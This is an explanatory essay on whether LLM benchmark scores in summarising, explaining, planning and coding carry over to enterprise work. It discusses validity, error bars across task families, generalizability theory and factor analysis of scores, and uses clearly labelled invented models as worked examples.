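# Whether benchmark tasks such as summarisation, explanation, planning and coding transfer to real enterprise uses of language models

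## The four kinds of test task and what transfer would mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer, a summary, a plan or software. Enterprise use means that an organisation's staff or software use such a model to do the organisation's work. Developers and buyers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored in a fixed way. Many of the items fall into a few kinds, typically summarising, explaining, planning and coding. People often infer from a high score on these items that a model will be useful at work, although nobody has tested it on the work tasks themselves.

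A task family is a group of test items that call for the same kind of work, such as summarising, and a task suite is the whole collection of families in one evaluation. The scorer is whatever decides whether an answer is good, which may be a program, another model, a list of criteria or a person. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps with tools such as files, browsers or company software, and the harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The target tasks are all the tasks a claim is meant to cover, in their real proportions. If the claim is "this model is good at insurance work", the target tasks are everything an insurer's staff would give the model, including routine requests.

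### An item from each family

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google researchers, has 1,719 items, many of them summarisation tasks. One gives the model a medical study of about 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words) on the risks of pregnancy after 40, and asks for a summary of outcomes across three kinds of complications. The model may use only the text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three other language models as judges. Each judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The judges also disqualify answers too vague to be useful. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the judges. But on 402 answers that people had already labelled, the judges passed between a third and just over half of the ones containing unsupported claims.

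Before models were used as judges, evaluators mostly compared a summary with a reference summary written by a person. The best-known measure, ROUGE, counts the word sequences that the two share. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, point out that such counts ignore meaning and agree poorly with human judgement. The reference summaries can also be inaccurate, and *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) found some in standard news datasets that were unfaithful to the articles they summarised.

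Explanations are harder for a program to check, because many different answers can be good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One question is about GDP, inflation and unemployment and the role of fiscal and monetary policy, and its follow-up is "Now, explain them again like I'm five." A judge model, GPT-4 in the original version, marks the answers from 1 to 10, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But the raters judged which answer they preferred, and nobody checked whether the explanations helped readers understand monetary policy. A newer test, *CGBench* (2025), gives the judge a firmer basis by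 having it compare the model's explanations with 2,680 by expert curators in clinical genetics.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of a planning benchmark. It contains 1,225 travel requests. In one, five people with pets want to leave Indianapolis and visit three cities in Colorado in seven days on a budget of $15,100, sleeping in entire rooms and eating Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food. The agent searches a closed database of nearly four million records, mostly flights, and writes a day-by-day plan. GPT-4-Turbo converts the plan into a structured table, and a program checks the table against eight common-sense rules (such as no repeated restaurants and no missing accommodation) and the travellers' stated limits. The main score, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that pass every check.

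A human annotator wrote the reference plan for the Colorado trip, and it had to pass the same checks. It begins with a drive of 19 hours and 21 minutes, followed by dinner in Grand Junction, which is allowed because no rule limits driving time.

The coding example, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses 2,294 bug reports and feature requests that programmers had resolved in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, 438,000 lines on average, and returns a patch (a set of edits). A program applies the patch and runs the project's tests, all of which must pass. At least one of these tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that nothing else has broken.

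One bug report concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator, which laid out a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model trained by Jimenez and colleagues, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests runs with the setting off, so the patch failed and scored zero on the benchmark, although most users would have called it a near miss.

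Scores have risen a lot since the 2023 paper, in which the best model resolved about 2% of the items. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that a later version, SWE-bench Verified, was meant to remove vague descriptions and overly specific tests. Anthropic reports that scores on this version rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

### Why these families became standard

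Benchmark tasks take this form largely for practical reasons. The whole task fits in a prompt, or in a prompt plus a folder of files. The source material was already available in web documents, public code, and open datasets of flights and restaurants. Scoring is also easy and inexpensive. Jimenez and colleagues say coding is attractive because problems can be hard for a model but easy to check by running tests. Zheng and colleagues turned to judge models because human ratings were slow and expensive. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write the travel requests and paid annotators an average of $0.80 per reference plan.

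These reasons are sensible, but none of them concerns how often the work comes up in an office or how much depends on it. They also affect which examples a benchmark includes. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept only those that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the test files, among other conditions. The roughly one in forty that remained are real work, but only the kind that comes with a way to check the answer.

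### The same tasks in an office

Every family has an office version, and the table sets an invented one beside each test item.

| Family | Test item | Office version | What the office adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Summarise a published study from its text alone | Summarise a disputed budget meeting for a manager who missed it | The history of the dispute, the decision the manager faces, things better left out of writing |
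| Explaining | Explain economic policy, then simplify it | Explain to a customer why the firm rejected her claim | Her file, approved legal wording, her reply, a possible complaint |
| Planning | Plan a week in Colorado from a closed database | Move forty staff to another floor while the phones stay open | Limits nobody has written down, colleagues who change their minds |
| Coding | Fix one reported bug in a public project | Change how the billing program rounds tax | Undocumented links to other systems, a reviewer's standards, wrong invoices |

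In the meeting example, the transcript shows that the finance director "had concerns", but not that she blocked the same proposal last year, which is the first thing the manager needs to know. The summary also has a particular reader, who will forward it, and the firm may have rules about naming individuals. The manager will probably reply with a question. If the summary attributes a commitment to the wrong person, somebody will act on the error.

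Test items typically leave out little context, and they rarely involve an audience, house rules, several rounds of exchange or consequences. Sometimes this is by design. Jacovi and colleagues, for example, told their prompt writers to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, complex reasoning or a reading of the author's tone and intent. This makes scoring cleaner, but it also removes most of what makes the disputed meeting difficult.

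Test builders can put some of this back. Wang and colleagues at the software company Atlassian built a 14-task benchmark largely from internal material, with items on the company's own acronyms and on summarising material such as meeting transcripts. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents a travel test in which the agent has to draw out preferences over several rounds of conversation and some requests have no solution. Consequences are much harder to build in. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, regards SWE-bench as a good benchmark but lists things it does not measure, most of which show up after the tests have passed: whether colleagues can maintain the code, how long they spend debugging it when it fails, whether it is secure and fast, and how well the model works alongside human developers.

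### Two kinds of validity

In measurement theory, the two things that can go wrong here are poor construct validity and poor external validity. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that this ability, the "construct", cannot be observed directly. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for tasks, people and settings other than those tested. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) singles out a situational form of it, which is whether a test predicts how a system will perform once deployed.

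The 19-hour drive is a problem of construct validity. If a plan like that passes, the pass rate measures compliance with a list of rules rather than planning ability. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel test, also scores needs that the traveller only implies. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, produced physically possible plans on 86% of tasks and met every stated and implied need on 51%. Even if a test captured travel planning perfectly, external validity would still be a problem, since skill with itineraries may not carry over to planning an office move. Usage of these terms varies, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats construct validity as a matter of external validity. The distinction is still useful because construct problems call for better scoring, while external ones call for a wider choice of tasks and settings.

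### Four questions in one

"Does the score transfer?" can mean at least four things.

*Coverage* is the share of the target tasks that are of a kind the suite contains, and it doesn't depend on the model being tested. *Rank transfer* holds when the model that scores higher on the test is also better at the real work. *Level transfer* holds when the success rate on the test is close to the success rate at the real work. *Benefit transfer* holds when a higher test score means that people or firms using the model get more or better work done. Psychologists have older names for two of these. Coverage is close to what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls content validity, and rank transfer is close to what it calls criterion validity, a correlation between the score and some outside standard.

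A test may have more than one success rate, which complicates level transfer. On *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 satisfied 92% of the individual checks but satisfied every check on only 63% of the items. The right rate to compare with performance in the office depends on whether a plan with one fault is still useful there.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. An insurer is choosing between two models, Heron and Plover. On a suite of the four families, Heron scores 85% and Plover 78%. The insurer reviews a week of staff requests and finds that 45% belong to one of the four families, so coverage is under half. It then runs both models on a random sample of all the requests and has the staff who made them judge the results. Heron's output is usable 58% of the time and Plover's 51%. Rank has transferred but level has not, so a staffing plan based on the 85% score would overestimate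 how much of Heron's output is usable.

Now suppose that each request takes 20 minutes by hand, and that staff read every draft, spot every bad one and redo it from scratch. The average time per request is

*t* = *r* + (1 − *p*) × 20,

where *r* is the reading time in minutes and *p* the share of usable drafts. Heron writes long drafts that take 6 minutes to read, which gives 6 + 0.42 × 20 = 14.4 minutes. Plover's are short and take 3 minutes: 3 + 0.49 × 20 = 12.8. Both models beat working by hand, but the one with the lower score saves more time, so benefit transfer fails between them even though rank transfer holds. If staff missed some of the bad drafts, the sums would change again, and the test score would give no hint of which way.

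The four questions also need different evidence. Coverage requires a record of what people ask for. Rank and level require the models' results on a fair sample of real work, and for level the scoring must be as strict as the people who will use the output. Benefit requires measuring people at work, which is much rarer. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations included technical performance, 30% included human-centred measures and 15% combined the two. In a post from around the start of 2025, Reiter compared SWE-bench with a workplace study of 26 engineers and knew of no data on whether a model that did well on the benchmark would also do well in such a study.

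## How far a result on a few tasks can be generalised

An evaluator with no measurements from the workplace has to infer how a model will perform on workplace tasks from how it performs on the benchmark tasks. Statisticians treat this as a sampling problem, with the benchmark tasks as the sample and the workplace tasks as the population. For this inference, the number of task families usually matters far more than the number of items, which benchmark builders tend to advertise.

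### Two sources of error

An invented model, Curlew, is tested on a suite with 500 items in each of the four task families. It scores 90% on summarising, 85% on explaining, 70% on planning and 55% on coding, so its mean is 75%.

That mean could differ from Curlew's success rate on the target tasks for two reasons. The builders could have written a different 500 summarising items, and the score would have moved a little. They could also have picked other families, such as reconciling accounts or answering complaints, and then the mean might have moved a lot. For *k* families of *n* items each, the two errors combine as

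variance of the mean = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*k* × *n*),

where *B* is the variance between families (how much the model's success rate differs from one kind of work to another) and *W* is the variance between items of the same family. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the mean and the figure it estimates. The formula assumes that somebody drew the families at random from the target tasks, with common kinds of work more likely to come up, and then drew the items at random within each family.

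Adding items raises *n*, which reduces only the second term. The first term shrinks only when more families are added to the suite. For Curlew, the first term is about 61.7 squared percentage points and the second is about 0.8, so the choice of families accounts for nearly 99% of the variance.

An evaluator who counts only the variation between items gets a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.8 points, or 73% to 77%. If the evaluator instead treats the four families as a random sample, the standard error is 7.9 points, which is the standard deviation of their scores (15.8 points) divided by the square root of four. With only four scores, the right multiplier is 3.18, from the *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of families). The interval is then about plus or minus 25 points, or 50% to 100%.

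Ten times as many items from the same families would narrow the margin of error only from 25.2 points to 25.0. Spreading the original 2,000 items over 20 families of 100 would narrow it to about 7.6, if the new families varied as much as the old ones. The original result has a standard error of 7.9 points, the same as 30 tasks drawn at random from the office's actual work would have with a 75% success rate. The 2,000 items therefore measure performance across the office about as precisely as 30 random tasks would.

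A buyer may care about one particular kind of work that the suite lacks. Performance on that work is even harder to predict, because a single family of tasks can lie far from the average. The standard error becomes 15.8 × √(1 + 1/4) = 17.7 points, and the interval is about plus or minus 56 points. That range, from 19% to well past 100%, excludes few possible scores.

### Why even these intervals are optimistic

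The more familiar multiplier of 1.96, from the normal distribution, would give plus or minus 15.5 points instead of 25. But it is appropriate only if the evaluator knows how much scores vary between families, and four scores give a poor estimate of that. By the usual calculation, Curlew's results are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere between 9 and 59 points, and the top of that range is impossible because scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. The *t* multiplier accounts for the uncertainty about variation, but it still depends on the family scores following a bell curve. Percentages that pile up near 100 don't, so the 25 is best read as somewhere in the tens of points.

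A bigger problem is that nobody drew the four families at random. They became standard largely because their tasks fit in a prompt and are easy to score. Families that share those features probably resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of office work. If so, the spread among their scores understates *B* and the interval is too narrow. The mean may also be off. If self-contained, checkable tasks are easier for models, or if developers train on them more, the whole interval is too high, and we couldn't tell from the four scores. The bias could also go the other way, since SWE-bench, when it was new, was surely harder than most of what people ask for at work.

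Theoretical arguments for testing on many tasks also assume that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues for judging models by the breadth of tasks they can do, and supports this with a mathematical result that, under this assumption, the error of the estimate falls as the number of tasks rises. In practice, the paper says, evaluators need a "diverse and representative sample", which a set of task families chosen for convenience doesn't provide.

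### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1960s about how far results on a few items can be generalised, and the best-known statement of the problem is Herbert Clark's from 1973. Suppose an experimenter asks 40 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. She analyses the people as a sample, so she can generalise to other readers, but she analyses the words as if they were all the nouns and verbs in the language. Another 20 nouns might have produced the opposite result. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because statisticians call a factor "fixed" when the levels in the study are the only ones of interest and "random" when they stand in for a larger set.

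Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often the standard tests reported a difference that didn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people alone, or among words alone, did so at least ten times as often as they should have. But the stricter tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words varied little.

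Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say that Clark's criticism changed how researchers analysed experiments with language, although they thought misconceptions about it were common. The criticism was also slow to reach neighbouring fields. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* addresses the same error in brain imaging, which few earlier papers in that field had discussed. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extended the criticism to psychology as a whole. He argues that psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they plainly mean to generalise over those too. This, he says, leads to "sweeping verbal generalizations" with little connection to the underlying numbers.

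The claim "Curlew is 75% reliable at office work, plus or minus 1.8 points" generalises from a few tasks to office work as a whole. The error bar covers variation among the test items but not variation among kinds of work.

### Error bars on model evaluations

Until recently, most benchmark results came without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, so that ordinary standard errors apply. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, he calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

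Miller also deals with questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When he allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The four-family suite is an extreme case, with 2,000 questions in four groups, and allowing for the groups raises Curlew's standard error more than eightfold. Miller's method works only if the groups are independent draws, and he explicitly leaves aside which benchmarks are worth running. His advice on the number of questions therefore applies to the second term of the formula.

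The way tasks are grouped can change a benchmark result. The issues in SWE-bench come from a handful of software projects. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compared ways of resampling the tasks on one SWE-bench leaderboard. Six models shared the top tier when the resampling kept the mix of projects fixed, but only four did when it sampled whole projects. The first method suits a claim about these projects, and the second a claim about projects like them.

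Evaluators have started to separate claims about the tasks tested from claims about similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs per task, reports one interval for how much the score would change with an equally reasonable set of tasks and another for how much it would change if the agent repeated the same tasks. Both approaches are improvements, but they only address generalisation to more tasks of the same kind. The coding intervals, for example, don't measure how well the agent would do at claims handling.

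When another model does the scoring, its judgements add a further source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that, on benchmarks such as MT-Bench, collecting more items can overcome the error from sampling them but doesn't remove the error from the judge.

### Generalizability theory

The general tool for such problems is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963 to study how far a person's test result depends on the particular questions, raters and occasion. Each of these is a "facet", and the theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from their combinations. The analyst can then work out, before collecting more data, whether adding questions or adding raters would improve reliability more.

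The theory requires the analyst to decide in advance what the claim is about, because the same variation can be signal for one claim and error for another. A common summary is the generalizability coefficient,

lasting differences ÷ (lasting differences + error),

with both parts measured as variances. It is 1 if the ranking would be the same under any conditions the claim covers, and 0 if the scores reveal nothing about lasting differences.

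*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 task attempts from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. Each benchmark on its own was very reliable for ranking complete systems (a model together with its harness), with reliability coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99. For ranking the models themselves, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Many models did well in one harness and less well in another, and each benchmark covered only two or three harnesses.

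Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding even an infinite number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise its coefficient for models by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already had 300 tasks, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more, raising the projected coefficient for ranking models across varied agent work from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and still give a coefficient of roughly 0.71.

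This is good evidence that the first term of the variance formula matters in practice. But Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the nine benchmarks as a sample of the agent benchmarks of the day. Their figures therefore apply to new benchmarks of that sort, and office tasks are a different population.

Results on a handful of benchmarks may not show whether a ranking of models would hold on others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks in four setups and ran a generalizability analysis on the five models with complete results. About 59% of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking might carry over to other benchmarks quite well or not at all. Using 12 benchmarks and twice as many setups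 would raise the coefficient to a projected 0.51.

### Ranking is sometimes easier

Curlew's interval of plus or minus 25 points describes the uncertainty in its mean score. A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better, and that can be less uncertain. If coding is hard for every model, it lowers every mean without changing their order. The uncertainty in the order depends on how much the *gap* between the models changes from one task family to another. Here is Curlew beside two invented rivals that have the same mean.

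| Family | Curlew | Dunlin | Snipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| Explaining | 85% | 82% | 76% |
| Planning | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| Coding | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| Mean | 75% | 70% | 70% |

Curlew leads Dunlin by 8, 3, 6 and 3 points on the four task families, an average of 5. Treating the families as a random sample gives an interval of about plus or minus 3.9 points around that average, so Curlew would probably still lead Dunlin on a different set of families. Its leads over Snipe are 12, 9, 4 and −5 points. These also average 5, but the interval is plus or minus 11.8, so Snipe could easily be ahead on a different set.

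Miller recommends the same approach for individual questions. Two models tend to score poorly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. By his formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between them.

Results on a few families of tasks can support a claim that one model is better than another if the gap between them is steady across those families, even though they are weak evidence of how well either model will perform on other tasks. The families still need to be a fair sample of the work the claim covers. A model with a steady lead across four kinds of self-contained task may not keep it when the work involves phoning a supplier.

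### If nobody claims a random sample

Benchmark builders could fairly object that they chose task families such as summarising and coding deliberately, because they matter, so an interval that assumes a random draw is irrelevant to what they wanted to measure. On this view, the families are fixed and plus or minus 1.8 points is the correct error bar.

The objection is right about the arithmetic. But if the families are fixed, the claim has to be fixed too: Curlew averages 75% on these four families, weighted equally, give or take 1.8 points. "Curlew is good at office work" is then unavailable, because it covers families that the suite doesn't contain. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, applies the same test to experimental materials. They count as a random sample when the researcher wants conclusions that hold for all materials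 of that kind. How the researcher came by them doesn't change what the claim needs. An evaluator can choose either reading, but not the narrow interval from one and the broad claim from the other. (How to phrase the narrower claim is a matter for later.)

Almost any sample will do if an effect is large and much the same everywhere, so people are often right to generalise from unrepresentative ones. Four families of tasks would be enough if language models had a general ability that shows up in every kind of work. They may have one, but that needs its own evidence, such as evidence that scores on different tests rise together. Curlew's own scores range from 55% to 90%, which already counts against expecting a similar level of performance across tasks.

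### Two conditions for carrying a result over

A test result can be generalised to a workplace without assuming that the kinds of task in the test were chosen at random. The overall success rate at work is the average of the success rates on each kind of task, weighted by each kind's share of the work. A test result therefore carries over if the test includes every kind of task done at work, weighted by its real share, and the success rate on each kind is the same in both settings.

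If the suite contains all the kinds of task but in the wrong proportions, simple reweighting can satisfy the first condition. Suppose an office's work is 50% summarising, 30% explaining, 15% planning and 5% coding. Curlew's expected success rate there is 83.8%. At a software firm with 10% summarising, 10% explaining, 20% planning and 60% coding, it is 64.5%. Both figures differ from the headline 75%, although Curlew's score on each kind of task is the same.

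Reweighting the scores can't show how a model performs on kinds of task the suite leaves out. In the earlier example of the insurer, 45% of staff requests belonged to one of the four families, and Heron scored 85% on the suite. Even if Heron succeeded at exactly 85% of those requests, its overall success rate could have been anywhere from 38% (if it failed at everything else) to 93% (if it succeeded at everything else). This 55-point range doesn't depend on how the families were chosen. Only testing more kinds of request, or some other evidence about the remaining ones, would narrow it.

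The second condition, that success within each kind of task is the same in both settings, is harder to check because one label can cover very different tasks. Summarising a published medical study and summarising a disputed budget meeting both count as summarisation, but a model may do well at one and not the other. The evaluator could use narrower kinds, such as "summarise a self-contained document" and "summarise a meeting for somebody who missed it". This makes the second condition more plausible, but the suite is then more likely to lack some of the kinds, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

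The ranking of models on a benchmark can carry over to enterprise use even if their scores don't. The order changes only if some models' performance drops more than others' between the benchmark and enterprise use, or if the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out favour a model that scored lower.

When the insurer tried Heron on a random sample of real requests, staff could use 58% of its output. The insurer couldn't tell from that figure alone which condition had failed. Heron may have still scored 85% on the familiar kinds of request and only about 36% on everything else, or it may have scored 58% on both because real summaries are harder than test summaries. The first case calls for new task families, and the second for more realistic items in the existing ones. To tell the two cases apart, the insurer would have to sort the sampled requests by kind and score each kind separately.

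## Whether scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is the best argument for generalising from a few task families to office work. If a single general ability explains all the scores, almost any decent test will measure it, and the choice of task families matters less than the sampling formula implies.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If scores roughly follow bell curves, 0.73 means that two models picked at random would swap places between two tests about 23% of the time. The subject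 of the tests made little difference. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is the standard way to work out how many separate abilities a set of scores reflects. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who wanted to explain in 1904 why people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. For language models, the steps are:

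1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that hard and easy tests count equally.
3. Find one number for each model (its factor score) and one for each test (its loading) so that *loading* × *factor score* comes as close as possible to the entries in the table.
4. Look for a second factor in what remains. A common rule is to keep it only if it explains more than a factor from a table of random numbers would.

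Suppose three tests share only one factor, and their loadings on it are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two tests should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. The rest comes from noise or from some skill that only one of the tests requires. Principal component analysis, a similar method to factor analysis, does not model that remainder separately.

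Recent analyses find one dominant factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and a second factor explained no more than would be expected from random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. These percentages add little to the correlations themselves. If 12 tests all correlated at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, the first component would account for 81% of the variance.

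The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider set of results with more missing scores and estimated those scores from similar models. Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's median correlation with those benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, so it is a poor guide to performance on at least one of them.

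### Ability or model size

A factor that all the tests share might reflect model size rather than an ability, because larger models do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of code draws.

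An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance. (Common variance is the part that the tests share, so this figure isn't comparable with the shares of total variance above.) Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the model, explained 47% of the differences in the factor score. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

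ability = *w* × log(size) + model's own deviation,

score = sum of (loading × ability) + test's own error.

Here *w* is how fast an ability grows with size, and the deviation is the difference between models of the same size. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for their flattening near 100%. After these changes, no single factor dominated, and the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concluded that the single general factor had been a proxy for size.

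Kearns's own comparisons don't quite support that. When he rescaled the scores but left size out of the model, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So it was mostly the rescaling that broke up the dominant factor. The average rank correlation between puzzles is a simpler and more informative check. It fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he subtracted what size alone would predict. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but models of similar size still tend to be good or bad at the same puzzles.

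Kearns also tested transfer directly. He hid one kind of puzzle at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the hidden scores, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his own statistical model. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant, but both beat size on all 19 puzzles. This is good evidence that a few tests can stand in for another of the same general type.

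### Two explanations for a common factor

Whether the factor extends to untested office work depends on why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all tasks, including untested ones. In the contingent case, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Scores still rise together, but only on the kinds of task developers have worked on. An insurer with unusual paperwork would benefit in the deep case but might not in the contingent one.

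Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models improve generally or developers train them for many separate skills at once. Epoch AI found a small second component in the scores, on which models rank higher if they are relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI reads this as slight evidence for the separate-skills explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI gives more weight to the money developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general improvement were enough.

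A cleaner test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no model had trained on. Outsiders can't easily build one because they don't know what the models have trained on. A test built from a firm's private records may come closer than most public benchmarks.

### Choosing between two leading models

Correlations also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart score differently on almost any task, which raises the correlation even between tests that rank current models differently. One of the benchmarks in its comparison has results for models from 2019 to 2025, a wider range than most buyers are choosing from.

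An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and each test adds its own variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two tests then correlate at 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.80. If the standard deviation of general ability is only 2 points among the leading models, the same two tests correlate at 2² ÷ (2² + 5²) = 0.14 within that group, and they would rank a random pair of leading models in opposite orders about 46% of the time.

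Zhu looked for this effect in real scores. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, and removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no drop. The adjustment also doesn't remove differences between large and small models released at the same time, so the remaining 59.6% is little help in comparing two leading models.

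*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) compared a narrower group of 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them from recent families. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items, each labelled by subject and skill by a language model. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 (29.5%) ranked in a different order on the science items than on the art and sports items. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.7 points.

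The BenchHub researchers then drew 100 tests of 1,000 items for each of four mixes. One mix was random, one was balanced by subject, and two copied the proportions of well-known benchmarks. A model's average accuracy moved by 3.4 points between mixes, and more than half of the comparisons showed a statistically significant change in a model's rank. With 100 draws per mix, even small changes reach significance, so that last figure makes the changes in rank look larger than they are.

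In their example of an English legal chatbot, they replaced a balanced mix of test items with legal items that required reasoning and free-form answers. Four of the top five models stayed in the top five, but the first and second swapped places. A law firm that chose the top model on the general test would have got the one that ranked second on the legal items.

Model rankings can differ between skills within a single field too. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the overall ranking of commercial models in corporate finance had an average correlation of 0.84 with their rankings on individual skills. For open-source models in personal finance, the average was 0.64. Both figures are slightly inflated because each skill counts towards the overall score.

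### What the correlations leave out

Scores on different tests can rise together because the tests share a format. All 19 of Kearns's puzzles were multiple choice, and the scoring program took whichever answer letter the model rated most probable. A model that was bad at matching answers to letters would lose marks on every puzzle, and factor analysis would count this as part of a general ability. Kearns accepts that the format may limit how far his results apply to open-ended questions. Zhu's 12 benchmarks are more varied, but one operator ran them all with the same harness, and Hardy and colleagues found that many models do well in one harness and less well in another. Neither Kearns nor Zhu gave models the same tasks in two formats, so we can't tell from their results how much of the correlation between scores is due to format.

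A bigger limitation is that correlation is evidence only about rank transfer. Heron and Plover both scored 27 points lower on the insurer's real requests but kept their order, and a drop that every model shares doesn't affect a correlation. Factor analysis removes this drop at the second step, when the analyst rescales each column to a mean of 0. A strong common factor also wouldn't narrow the wide interval around Curlew's 75%, because that interval came from differences between kinds of work for a single model.

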